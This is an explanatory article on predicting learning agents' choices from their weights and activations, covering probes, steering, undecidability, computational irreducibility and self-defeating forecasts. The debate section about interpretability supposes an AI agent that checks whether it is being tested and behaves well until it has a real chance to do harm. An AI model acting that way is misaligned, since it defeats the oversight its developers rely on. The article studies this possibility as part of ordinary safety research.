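# Predicting a learning agent's decisions from its low-level computation

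## What it means to predict a learning agent's choice from its computation

A learning agent is a system that acts, receives a signal of how well things went, and changes in ways that tend to bring more of that signal. Examples include a chess program that improves by playing, a chatbot tuned on people's ratings, and a rat in a maze. Each chooses its actions through a process that people could in principle inspect, such as arithmetic in a computer or signalling between cells in a brain. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have tried to predict what an agent will do by inspecting this process, and sometimes to change what it does. One motive is safety. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that might run a red light to shorten its journey. Predicting this in advance would give people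 time to intervene.

We can describe that car as having registered a clear crossing, put speed first and chosen to go. This is a decision-level description, which uses options, beliefs, goals, values and choices. We can also describe the car's low-level computation, which consists of a network's weights (the numbers set by training, often billions of them), the activations that a particular camera image produces, and the sums that end in a command to the accelerator. The counterpart in an animal is its cells and their signals. A decision here means the selection of one action, or one course of action, from several the agent could have taken. Using the word doesn't imply that the agent is conscious.

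### Reward, value and choice

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, the agent is in some situation at each step and takes an action. The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The analyst has some choice in what counts as one action. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training on human ratings usually treats the whole reply as a single action.

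Reward is a number that marks how good the immediate result of an action was. It makes a poor guide on its own, because a good move often pays off later, so most agents also estimate a value function: the total future reward to expect from a situation. In the notation of the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024),

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where s is the situation and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps off is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps off is worth 0.84, which gives the agent a slight reason to hurry. A close relative, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on.

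Values still have to turn into a choice. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest value every time. The softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule, spreads its bets:

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), with the sum over all available actions b

The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy and picks the highest-valued action, and at high temperatures it approaches a random pick. Researchers who study human behaviour use the same formula because people's choices are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) writes it with an inverse temperature β = 1/τ, so choices follow the values more consistently when β is larger.

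For example, an agent might choose between two actions using a softmax rule with a temperature of 0.2. If it correctly estimates their values as 1.0 and 0.6, the gap of 0.4 divided by the temperature is 2, and it takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. If it instead overestimates the second value by 0.5, as 1.1, the gap becomes −0.1, the ratio becomes −0.5, and the first action's probability falls to about 38%. The agent now usually takes the worse action, even though its choice rule hasn't changed.

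How much damage the error does depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Chance of first action, estimates 1.0 and 0.6 | Chance of first action, estimates 1.0 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 48% |

The same arithmetic applies when an observer misreads the agent's estimate. If the estimate is 0.6 but the observer reads it as 1.1, the observer expects the first action 38% of the time, while the agent takes it 88% of the time. A low-temperature agent is therefore very easy to predict from exact values, but even slightly wrong values can easily lead to a bad prediction.

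The estimates themselves come from experience. After each step the agent compares the value it expected with the reward it got plus the value it now expects:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s′ is the new situation and δ is the reward prediction error, also called the temporal difference error. The agent corrects its old estimate by adding a fraction η of this error: V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ. Suppose a game-playing agent estimates its chance of winning at 0.5 before its opponent blunders and 0.8 afterward. With no discounting, the error is +0.3, although no reward has arrived yet.

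### Reward that comes from a model

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided the need for such a rule by showing people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asking which clip was better. They used the answers to train a learned reward model, a network that estimates how good an outcome is.

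The fitting rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. It takes the probability that a person prefers A to B to be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the network's scores for the two clips. This is the softmax rule again, at temperature 1, with the human judge as the one who chooses. Training adjusts the network to make −log P as small as possible for the preferences people actually gave. With scores of 2 and 1 the predicted preference for A is 73%. The penalty is 0.31 if the person did pick A and 1.31 if they picked B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people slip up even when the difference is obvious.

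Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference between scores matters. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and an observer who finds a reward of 7.3 inside a system learns nothing from it without another score to compare it with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and concludes that a reward model should be judged by its accuracy on fresh comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

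### Where learned reward enters the choice

Many language models use a learned reward model only during training. The reward model takes the place of the environment, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting network. Developers can then deploy the policy alone, with no reward model running when the chatbot answers. The score that the reward model would give a reply is evidence of what training pushed towards, but it is not used to produce the reply.

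There may be no single reward model. Some training methods use the comparisons directly, without a reward model, and others reward answers that a program can check. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, several recent recipes train a set of specialist networks and then train a single final network to imitate them all. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten.

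A planning agent uses its estimates when it chooses. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program that reached superhuman play in the three board games without access to their rules. To pick a move, MuZero first converts the board into a list of numbers. For any imagined move, one part of the network predicts the reward and the next list of numbers, and another part estimates the value of the imagined position and the likely next moves. A search repeats this 800 times per move in board games (50 in Atari), returning more often to promising lines, and the program then picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of visits. Changing a value estimate can therefore change the next move. An observer can also read the search results as a plan, although MuZero runs a new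 search at every step and may drop the plan one move later.

The boundary between these cases is blurry. MuZero still played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing from the policy network alone, so training had apparently given the policy much of the benefit of search. Chung and colleagues distinguish explicit planners like MuZero from implicit planners and from agents that show no sign of planning. Implicit planners have no separate model of the world yet behave as if they plan. For instance, they do better when given more computing steps. A language model can also move between the cases if its operator has it write several answers and uses a reward model to keep the best.

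Animals keep learning while they act, so predicting their choices requires knowing their learning rule as well as their current value estimates. Barto and co-authors (1990) used the temporal difference rule as a model of classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal that regularly precedes food or some other event. For an agent that learns this way, predictions from recorded values become outdated. Suppose the earlier agent, which overrated its second action at 1.1, actually receives a reward of 0.6 for it. With η at 0.2, the first try produces an error of −0.5 and lowers the estimate to 1.0, which makes the agent indifferent between the two actions. A second try lowers the estimate to 0.92 and raises the probability of choosing the better action to 60%. With frozen weights, that probability would have stayed at 38% indefinitely.

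### Determined, predictable, controllable, understandable

"Determined" and "predictable" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An action is determined if the agent's prior state and inputs leave only one possibility. It is predictable if someone with limited information and time can say beforehand what it will be. A process can be fully determined even if there is no way to predict its outcome faster than running it, a property known as computational irreducibility. Conversely, the values of the softmax agent in the example do not determine any single choice, but we can predict that over 1,000 independent choices at those values it will take the first action about 880 times, give or take ten or so.

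Control means being able to make an agent take one action instead of another, and it requires little understanding of the agent's computation. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips with about an hour of human feedback, without needing to know what any weight in the network did. Prediction without control is also common. A signal that reliably precedes an action may be only a by-product, in which case changing the signal would not change the action.

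Understanding an agent means having an account of it that a person can follow and reason with. This does not guarantee that the person can predict what the agent will do. For example, if an agent uses a softmax rule to choose between two actions it values equally, we can fully understand how it chooses and still predict its next choice no better than chance.

### Four targets of prediction

The most demanding target is the exact next action, or the next several. Chung and colleagues write it as the probability of a particular sequence of actions over the next L steps, given the current situation and action:

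P(Aₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₂, …, Aₜ₊L | Sₜ, Aₜ)

With L set to 5, a prediction earned credit only if all five steps were right. This is harsh, because a predictor that is right 90% of the time at each step, independently, gets all five right only 59% of the time.

A looser target is whether an event happens within some number of steps. The red light is an example. Chung and colleagues used another in the puzzle game Sokoban, where they predicted whether the agent would stand on a marked tile within the next five moves. Many different action sequences lead to the same event, so a predictor can get the outcome right even if it is wrong about the route. But it can also fail in a new way, if the agent's computation doesn't include the thing the observer cares about. The marked tile had no effect on reward, and Chung and colleagues suspect that some of their agents did not represent it.

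Often a developer only needs to know how often something happens across many situations, such as how many replies in a million will contain a dangerous instruction, and does not have to predict any single reply. The softmax agent's frequency of 88% is known almost exactly, but a guess about any one of its choices will be wrong about one time in eight unless the observer can also see the random numbers.

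The last target is a general tendency, such as "this assistant interrupts too much". *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied when a language model should speak up in a group conversation. Qwen3-8B spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have kept quiet if it answered without written reasoning, and at 23% with reasoning. A tendency is the vaguest of the four targets and the only one that people routinely apply to situations nobody has sampled. It is also the easiest to overgeneralize, as the drop from 99% to 23% shows.

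### Running a copy

If the agent is a program, running a copy of it on identical inputs predicts its choice almost by definition. This method is trivial, however, because the copy performs the same computation as the agent. The observer gets the result no earlier in the process, with no less computation, and with no better idea of why the agent made that choice.

Even this requires more than the weights. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave a large language model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model should always have chosen the most likely token. The runs produced 80 different texts, which matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

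The texts differed because the server was also handling other users' requests. It processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When He forced the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a speed test on a smaller model the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. So each original run was determined, but partly by the traffic on the server, which no individual user could know.

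Predicting an agent by running a copy of it is harder when the agent acts in the world. What the agent does in five steps depends on what it will see by then, so the copy needs a source for those inputs. Chung and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the environment and ran the agent inside it. They note that a perfect imitation would make a separate predictor unnecessary. If the imitation is poor, however, the agent meets situations unlike anything in its training and may behave differently from the original. Copying is also impossible when the agent is an animal, such as a rat.

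A prediction from inspecting the agent's computation is useful if it comes before the action, takes less computation than a full run, or is stated in terms that people understand. It can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a probe that predicts the action halfway through the computation is early, but it may not explain the choice. A statement that the agent "wants to save time" is easy to understand, but it may not correspond to anything in the network. Researchers try to determine whether it does by looking for a causal abstraction, which is a mapping between the description and the network under which corresponding interventions on each have matching effects.

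### Reading and changing activations

Most of the experimental work relies on a few simple tools. An activation is the number that a unit of a network takes on for a given input, and the activations of one layer form a list h, commonly thousands of numbers long. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from that list. To build one, a researcher runs the agent on many situations, saves h each time along with the action that followed, and fits a weight for each entry, so that

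p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes as close as possible to the observed actions. The fact need not be an action. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to estimate the chance that a language model's answer would turn out correct. They had a theoretical reason to look. Under an ideal softmax policy, log P(a) equals (Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ, with V a slightly modified value function, so a network that has only ever learned a good policy may carry information about value as well.

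A probe finds only a correlation, so researchers use steering to test whether what it found affects behaviour. They replace the activations h with h + αv during a run, where v is a chosen vector and α a scaling factor, and watch for a change in behaviour. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a direction in the activations of reasoning models that correlated with the decision to call an external tool. Steering along it flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test. The low end of that range shows that a direction can predict a decision and still give weak control over it. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports a similar vector that transfers across tools, subject areas and phrasings of the request.

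Ablation removes something instead, typically by setting units to zero. Xu and colleagues zeroed the 1% of units in a layer that their value probe relied on most. They did this in four layers, one at a time, and average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.6%. The random comparison is essential, but it doesn't rule out an explanation that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the chosen units may have unusually large activations, and losing such units could damage a network whatever they encode.

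Accuracy can be a misleading score for a probe when the action is rare. In the data that Mendi and Bent used, only about 13% of moments called for the assistant to speak, so a rule that always answers "stay silent" is right about 87% of the time without using any information about the moment. The usual remedy is to report the AUROC, the chance that the predictor scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing and the always-silent rule both get 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

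A high AUROC is hard to interpret without a baseline that receives only what the agent observes. The activations of a fixed network are a function of its inputs (plus whatever it has stored from earlier steps), so they cannot hold information about the coming action that those inputs lack, but they can hold it in a form that a small classifier can use. Chung and colleagues gave their baseline only the current situation and action. Even where activations predicted better than this baseline, the researchers left open whether the agent had stored a plan or the network had just converted the raw image into something easier to learn from.

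Mendi and Bent compared a probe on their model's activations with a baseline classifier given only the text of the conversation. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe predicted the decision to speak with an AUROC of 0.664, and the text classifier reached 0.631. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the probe's score isn't evidence that a decision was already forming. For a version of the model trained to answer at once, without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the same point and the text classifier reached 0.621.

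The probe's score on the first model's activations rose to 0.976 after the model had finished reasoning. By then the model had written a paragraph of argument that left traces in its activations, so a probe applied that late may only be detecting information that anyone could get by reading the paragraph.

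## Theorems on unpredictability: undecidability, computational irreducibility and self-reference

Running a copy of an agent predicts its choice but takes as much computation as the agent itself. Several theorems rule out prediction methods that would work on every program. These theorems are sound, but they concern all possible programs, unlimited running times or agents that learn of the forecast, so they often don't apply to a network with frozen weights. Writers on AI and on free will still often cite them as proof that nobody can foresee what an advanced system, or a person, will do.

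### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program will ever halt on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Suppose a program, H, could. Someone could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "loops", D halts. When D is given its own text, H gives the wrong answer either way, so H cannot exist.

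In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. If we treat an agent as a program that turns observations into actions, his theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some agents have and others lack, such as "sometimes deletes a user's files". No algorithm can examine the code of an arbitrary agent and always determine correctly whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover structural questions, and an algorithm can easily check, for example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

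The proof turns a perfect checker of agents into a solution to the halting problem. Given any program M and input i, we write an agent that first runs M on i in private and then, if that run ever finishes, deletes a file. This agent deletes a file exactly when M halts on i. A checker that could always determine whether an agent deletes files would therefore also determine whether M halts, which Turing showed to be impossible. To cover another property, we replace the deletion with some behaviour that has that property. (This assumes that an agent that runs forever without acting lacks the property. If such an agent has it, we can use the opposite property instead.)

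Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI safety in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a judge function that marks each output of a model as acceptable or not, and show that no single verifier can decide for every model whether all its outputs are acceptable.

Rice's theorem is about checkers that must give a correct answer for arbitrary agents. It doesn't identify any particular agent whose behaviour is unpredictable, and it allows for a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". For example, a checker could approve only agents whose code contains no means of deleting files. It would never approve an agent that deletes files, though it would reject some harmless agents that could delete them but never do.

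### Networks that always finish

A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of simple operations for each input, so it always halts, and we can find out what it does with a particular input by running it. Even a question about all possible inputs is decidable, as Melo and colleagues note, because an input of L bits can take only 2^L values and we could try each one. This is infeasible in practice even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 784 bits and so about 10²³⁶ possible values. Other methods avoid trying every input, but many questions of this kind remain hard in the worst case. The obstacle is computing time, which a better method or more computing power can reduce.

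Every real computer has finite memory, so in principle the same reasoning applies to any program that runs on one. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a computer this way would take a much bigger computer, and checking that bigger computer would take an even bigger one.

A network that runs in a loop may no longer be guaranteed to halt. A language model keeps writing until it produces a token that marks the end of the text, and nothing in its design ensures that it ever will. Operators therefore cap the length of the reply. An agent built from the model adds an outer loop, in which the model calls a tool, receives the result and continues, perhaps keeping notes in files that can grow without limit. Melo and colleagues propose that developers build only systems that must reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, for instance because a counter stops them. The judge function could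 then inspect each output before release and substitute a harmless one if necessary. They also suggest limiting the number of final states to around 32, so that human specialists could study each one.

A step counter is easy to build and removes the undecidability. But it doesn't make the agent safe, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, because ten steps may be enough to do serious damage. The filter also needs a judge function that can recognise damage, and writing one may be as hard as the original problem. They also offer a version in which the agent's objective includes a large penalty for running too long, but this is weaker than a counter because a trained agent may keep going anyway.

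Gumbau Mezquita objects that a cap on running time helps with only one fixed system at a time. A system that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the change. Restricting attention to finite systems doesn't solve this, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The objection is serious for agents that modify themselves without limit, but it has little force against a network whose weights stay frozen, since developers who retrain the network can check the new version separately.

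### Computational irreducibility

Even an agent that is sure to halt may be computationally irreducible. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram calls a system irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many steps of computation as running it. By contrast, the orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position a million years from now without computing its positions in between.

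Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these "elementary" rules. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes white if all three cells are white, all three are black or only the left one is black, and otherwise it becomes black. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. Wolfram suspects that human brains also follow definite laws and are irreducible, and that this is why people seem to have free will.

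Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that Wolfram's book gives examples of irreducibility but no exact definition. Mathematicians have proved exact results that capture parts of the idea. One of them, the time hierarchy theorem, shows without any unproved assumption that computers can solve more problems when given substantially more time. For instance, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about 2²ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in about 2ⁿ.

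Krumm and Müller describe how the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this kind of reasoning to decisions. Suppose a predictor could take any agent that decides within T steps and forecast its decision in far fewer than T. Someone could then write an agent that runs the predictor on the agent's own code and does the opposite of the forecast. This agent would still decide within T steps, so the forecast should be right, but the agent's design makes it wrong. Any fully general predictor must therefore sometimes take longer than the agent.

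The argument doesn't exclude a fast predictor designed for one agent, or one that is occasionally wrong. It is also about the number of computational steps, not the time they take, so an observer whose computer is ten times as fast as the agent's could simulate the agent and finish before the agent does.

We can find the colour of one Rule 110 cell after t steps by simulating every cell that could influence it. This takes t² updates, or a million for t = 1,000. With enough processors working in parallel, it takes only t rounds, as Griffeath and Moore explain for cellular automata in general in *Life Without Death is P-complete*. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. This means that if a parallel method could predict it in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size,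 every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time would have such a method. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist for all these problems, but nobody has proved that any of the problems lacks one.

Even if they are right, the result rules out only very large speedups. It would exclude a general method whose running time grows like (log t)², but not one whose running time grows like √t, which could predict a million steps in about 1,000 rounds.

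Krumm and Müller also report a definition by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye that is closer to Wolfram's idea. If f(n) is the state of a process after n steps, the process is irreducible when every efficient program for f(n) essentially has to compute f(1) through f(n − 1) along the way. It is unclear how many processes meet this definition.

Krumm and Müller's own proposal concerns what a prediction must contain, however long it takes. They imagine a cook named John who makes a certain omelette because he remembers his late wife, and a computer that correctly predicts this from a scan of his brain and apartment. They conjecture that the computer's calculation must usually include something that corresponds to the memory, because a machine that can reproduce the output of any program will usually do so by simulating the program step by step. They call this property computational sourcehood.

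They could not settle the conjecture, partly because it is hard to define what it means for one computation to contain another. One of their examples is a machine that only counts. If we allow a complicated enough rule for reading its state, the rule can take the number on the counter, simulate any program for that many steps and output the result. The counter then appears to contain every program. They also describe a machine that does simulate other programs but encrypts its working, so that no simple rule can read it. Researchers who train probes face a similar trade-off, because a powerful probe may compute the answer itself, while a simple one may miss information that the network uses.

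### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the much stronger claim that every truly autonomous system is undecidable in some respect. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its current input and that help generate its actions, and if it can sense and change its environment. Azadi constructs an agent that works as a universal computer, with its internal states as the control unit and the environment as the memory. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether this agent will ever reach a given state.

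The construction shows only that some autonomous agents are undecidable. A simple robot is a counterexample to the general claim. Suppose the robot looks after two floor tiles and alternates between cleaning the tile it is on and moving to the other one, with one bit of memory to record which action comes next. It meets all three conditions, but the robot and the floor together have only 16 possible states (two positions, two memory states and four combinations of clean and dirty tiles). If no new dirt arrives, the system must start repeating itself within 16 steps, so we can answer any question about its future by watching it for that long.

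Azadi's proof of universal computing power avoids such cases by adding the condition that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. The definition of autonomy doesn't include this condition, and no real agent meets it. The proof also requires an environment with unlimited memory, and Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unbounded resources.

Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility has a separate problem. Under this definition, a process is irreducible only if the shortest program that turns its input into its outcome is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the rule of the process is such a program, and its length stays the same however many steps it runs for. Rule 110 would therefore not be irreducible, although Azadi uses it as the standard example of an irreducible process.

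### Forecasts that reach the agent

Turing's and Lloyd's arguments both rely on a program that obtains a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite. People can do this too. In 1960 the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that this matters even if the brain works like a machine. Suppose an observer writes down a complete and accurate description of what your brain is about to do. The description stays accurate if the observer keeps it from you, but if you read it and believe it, your brain changes and the description is no longer accurate. The observer could allow for this change in advance, but the new description would be accurate only if you believed it, so you would not be mistaken in rejecting it.

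In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a person whose main aim is to defeat predictions. If this person has the same data, scientific laws and computing power as the predictor, they can work out the prediction without being told it and then do something else. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed, without argument, that the predictor and the avoider could both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation, so the time each needs depends on the time the other has. There may be no pair of time limits that gives both enough time. The prediction can succeed if the avoider runs out of time, and if the predictor runs out, it fails simply because it was too slow.

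Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, express the conflict in terms of programs. Let A(S, i) be a predictor that outputs the choice, 0 or 1, that agent S will make on input i. They define an agent R that, when given a program p, outputs 1 − A(p, p). Given its own program, R outputs 1 − A(R, R), so a correct prediction A(R, R) would have to equal 1 − A(R, R). Neither 0 nor 1 equals one minus itself, so the predictor cannot correctly predict what R does when given its own program.

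Nayakar and Srikanth link this to a theory in which free will is uncomputable and comes from outside physics. The proof gives little support to that theory, because R is an ordinary program, the predictor plus one subtraction. If the predictor never halts, neither does R, and R makes no choice. Other defenders of free will, such as the philosopher Christian List, place free choice at the psychological level of description and do not need uncomputability.

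An announced forecast doesn't have to defeat itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that someone who publishes a forecast about an election or a market can often allow for the public's reaction. Let p be the announced probability that an agent will do A, and f(p) the actual probability that it does A after learning of the announcement. The forecast comes true if f(p) = p. Consider a mild contrarian with

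f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

If the forecaster announces 0.9, the actual probability is 0.18, and if the forecaster announces 0.1, it is 0.82. Both forecasts are badly wrong. An announced probability p is correct only if p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5.

The forecaster can also find this value by trial and error, each time announcing the probability that the previous announcement produced. Each step shrinks the distance from 0.5 by a fifth. Starting at 0.9, the announcements go to 0.18, 0.76, 0.30 and 0.66, and eventually settle at 0.5.

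A self-fulfilling value, where f(p) = p, exists whenever f is continuous. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. For a deterministic contrarian, f is not continuous. If the contrarian does A when the announced probability is below 0.5 and refuses otherwise, f(p) jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 and never equals p, so every announcement is wrong.

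The softmax rule connects the two kinds of contrarian. Suppose an agent values A at 1 − p and the alternative at p, where p is the forecast probability of A, so it prefers the option forecast as less likely. At any temperature above zero, its choice probability changes continuously with p, and a forecast of p = 0.5 is correct. The curve becomes steeper around p = 0.5 as the temperature falls, and trial and error stops working at temperatures below 0.5. At a temperature of zero, with a fixed rule for ties, no correct forecast exists.

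An announcement of 0.5 is no more informative than a coin flip. But a third party who knows what the forecaster announced can predict the deterministic contrarian completely. For example, an announcement of 0.7 will make it refuse. So the difficulty arises only when the agent receives the forecast or can work it out. A researcher who reads a network's activations can usually avoid it by keeping the forecast out of the network's inputs.

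### Irreducibility as an argument against interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and activations to work out how it produces its behaviour. Peter Park (2022) argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* that such work is unlikely to yield reliable predictions about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

Park's argument rests on a comparison with ecology. Ecologists find it hard to predict how an invasive species will affect a new habitat, because the outcome depends on many species that all respond to one another. Park expects an advanced agent and its surroundings to form a similar system, which would plausibly be computationally irreducible. The most efficient way to predict the agent would then be to run it in exactly the environment in question, even if data from inside the agent were available. Simple models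 can still make reliable predictions, but only about limited aspects of such systems. For example, evolutionary theory predicts that most sexually reproducing species will have roughly equal numbers of male and female offspring. Park therefore favours safety measures that don't require detailed knowledge of the network, such as restricting an agent's actions and making it less dangerous to test.

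In a reply below the post, Erik Jenner agreed that nobody will predict an advanced agent's every action without running it, but thought that coarser predictions might still be possible. For example, we can't tell which moves the chess program AlphaZero will make, but if we know roughly how it works, we can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation in an agent that seems to check whether the agent is still in a test environment, and discover that changing the result makes the agent behave very differently. Jenner called this example unrealistically optimistic but thought Park's argument didn't rule it out. He also doubted that safe testing could replace interpretability, since a deceptive agent might behave well until it had a real opportunity to do harm.

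Beth Barnes objected that the argument proves too much, because we make many useful predictions about people from their goals, habits and knowledge despite human complexity. Park agreed, and explained that the main point was that it is difficult to identify someone's intentions from access to their brain. This is a much weaker claim about the difficulty of a measurement, and computational irreducibility does little to support it.

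Networks also look easier to measure than brains. Park used the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain, as a cautionary tale. Beren Millidge, who had worked in neuroscience, replied that researchers know a network's exact wiring, learning algorithm and training data. They can record every activation without error, change anything in the network and repeat the experiment on identical copies. Neuroscientists can do almost none of this with brains. The Human Brain Project may also have failed because of poor management and inflated goals.

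Another commenter criticised the concept of irreducibility for treating predictability as a yes-or-no property when it is a matter of degree. The commenter also noted that chemists and ecologists both rely on simplified models, which work well in unfamiliar conditions in chemistry but badly in ecology. Simplified models of networks might turn out to be like those in either field.

Park's most persuasive remaining point is that an explanation may fit a network's behaviour in every tested situation and still fail in a new one. Researchers can't create every situation in advance. Park's example was a world in which someone has broken a widely used form of encryption. This problem limits prediction from internals, but it also limits ordinary testing, and it would remain even if every network were computationally reducible.

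Park offered no proof that trained networks are irreducible. Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* gives some experimental support for a related view. He replaced neural networks with grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. To train a grid, he switched the rule of one randomly chosen cell at a time and kept any switch that didn't make the result worse. One task was to produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Training succeeded, but the solutions it found usually behaved in complicated ways with no recognisable mechanism, even though Wolfram could easily construct a simple solution by hand.

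Wolfram concludes that people should expect to find limited "pockets of computational reducibility" in trained systems, but no general explanation of how those systems work. His experiments show that training can succeed without producing an understandable mechanism, but not how common these pockets are in large networks or whether they include the choices people want to predict.

### Predictable summaries of irreducible processes

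Cellular automata offer a way to test whether coarse predictions can survive irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched for simplified versions of the 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, which discards information. Let C be this replacement, f_A one step of the original automaton A, and f_B one step of a simpler automaton B. Then B is a coarse-graining of A if

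C(f_A applied T·t times to a) = f_B applied t times to C(a)

for every starting row a and every number of steps t. T is the number of original steps that correspond to one coarse step, and in their method it equals N. The condition means that we get the same result whether we run the original and then simplify, or simplify first and then run the simpler automaton. It leaves no room for error.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If we group its cells in threes and make a coarse cell black only if all three are black, the coarse cells follow Rule 128 exactly. Under Rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Large black regions therefore shrink from their edges at a steady rate, and we can predict without simulating the original cells when each region will vanish.

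Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions, which they list in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspect that more computing power would reveal coarse-grainings for these too. The search grows quickly with block size, from 65,534 ways to sort the possible blocks of four cells into black and white to more than four billion for blocks of five.

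As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible. It has a predictable coarse-graining, in which each block of five cells becomes one coarse cell. The coarse cell is black if its block is white, black, white, black, white, and it is white otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce this sequence, so the sequence can appear only in the starting row, and every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onward. This prediction about an irreducible process is exact but almost useless, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the resulting behaviour trivial. The coarse-graining of Rule 146 is much more informative, but they could not show that the rule is irreducible.

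They did build an irreducible automaton that has an informative summary. Each of its cells has two parts, one that follows Rule 110 and one that follows Rule 128. Ignoring the Rule 110 part leaves a summary that is easy to predict. This is unsurprising, since the two parts never interact, but the example rules out any general theorem that irreducible processes have only trivial summaries.

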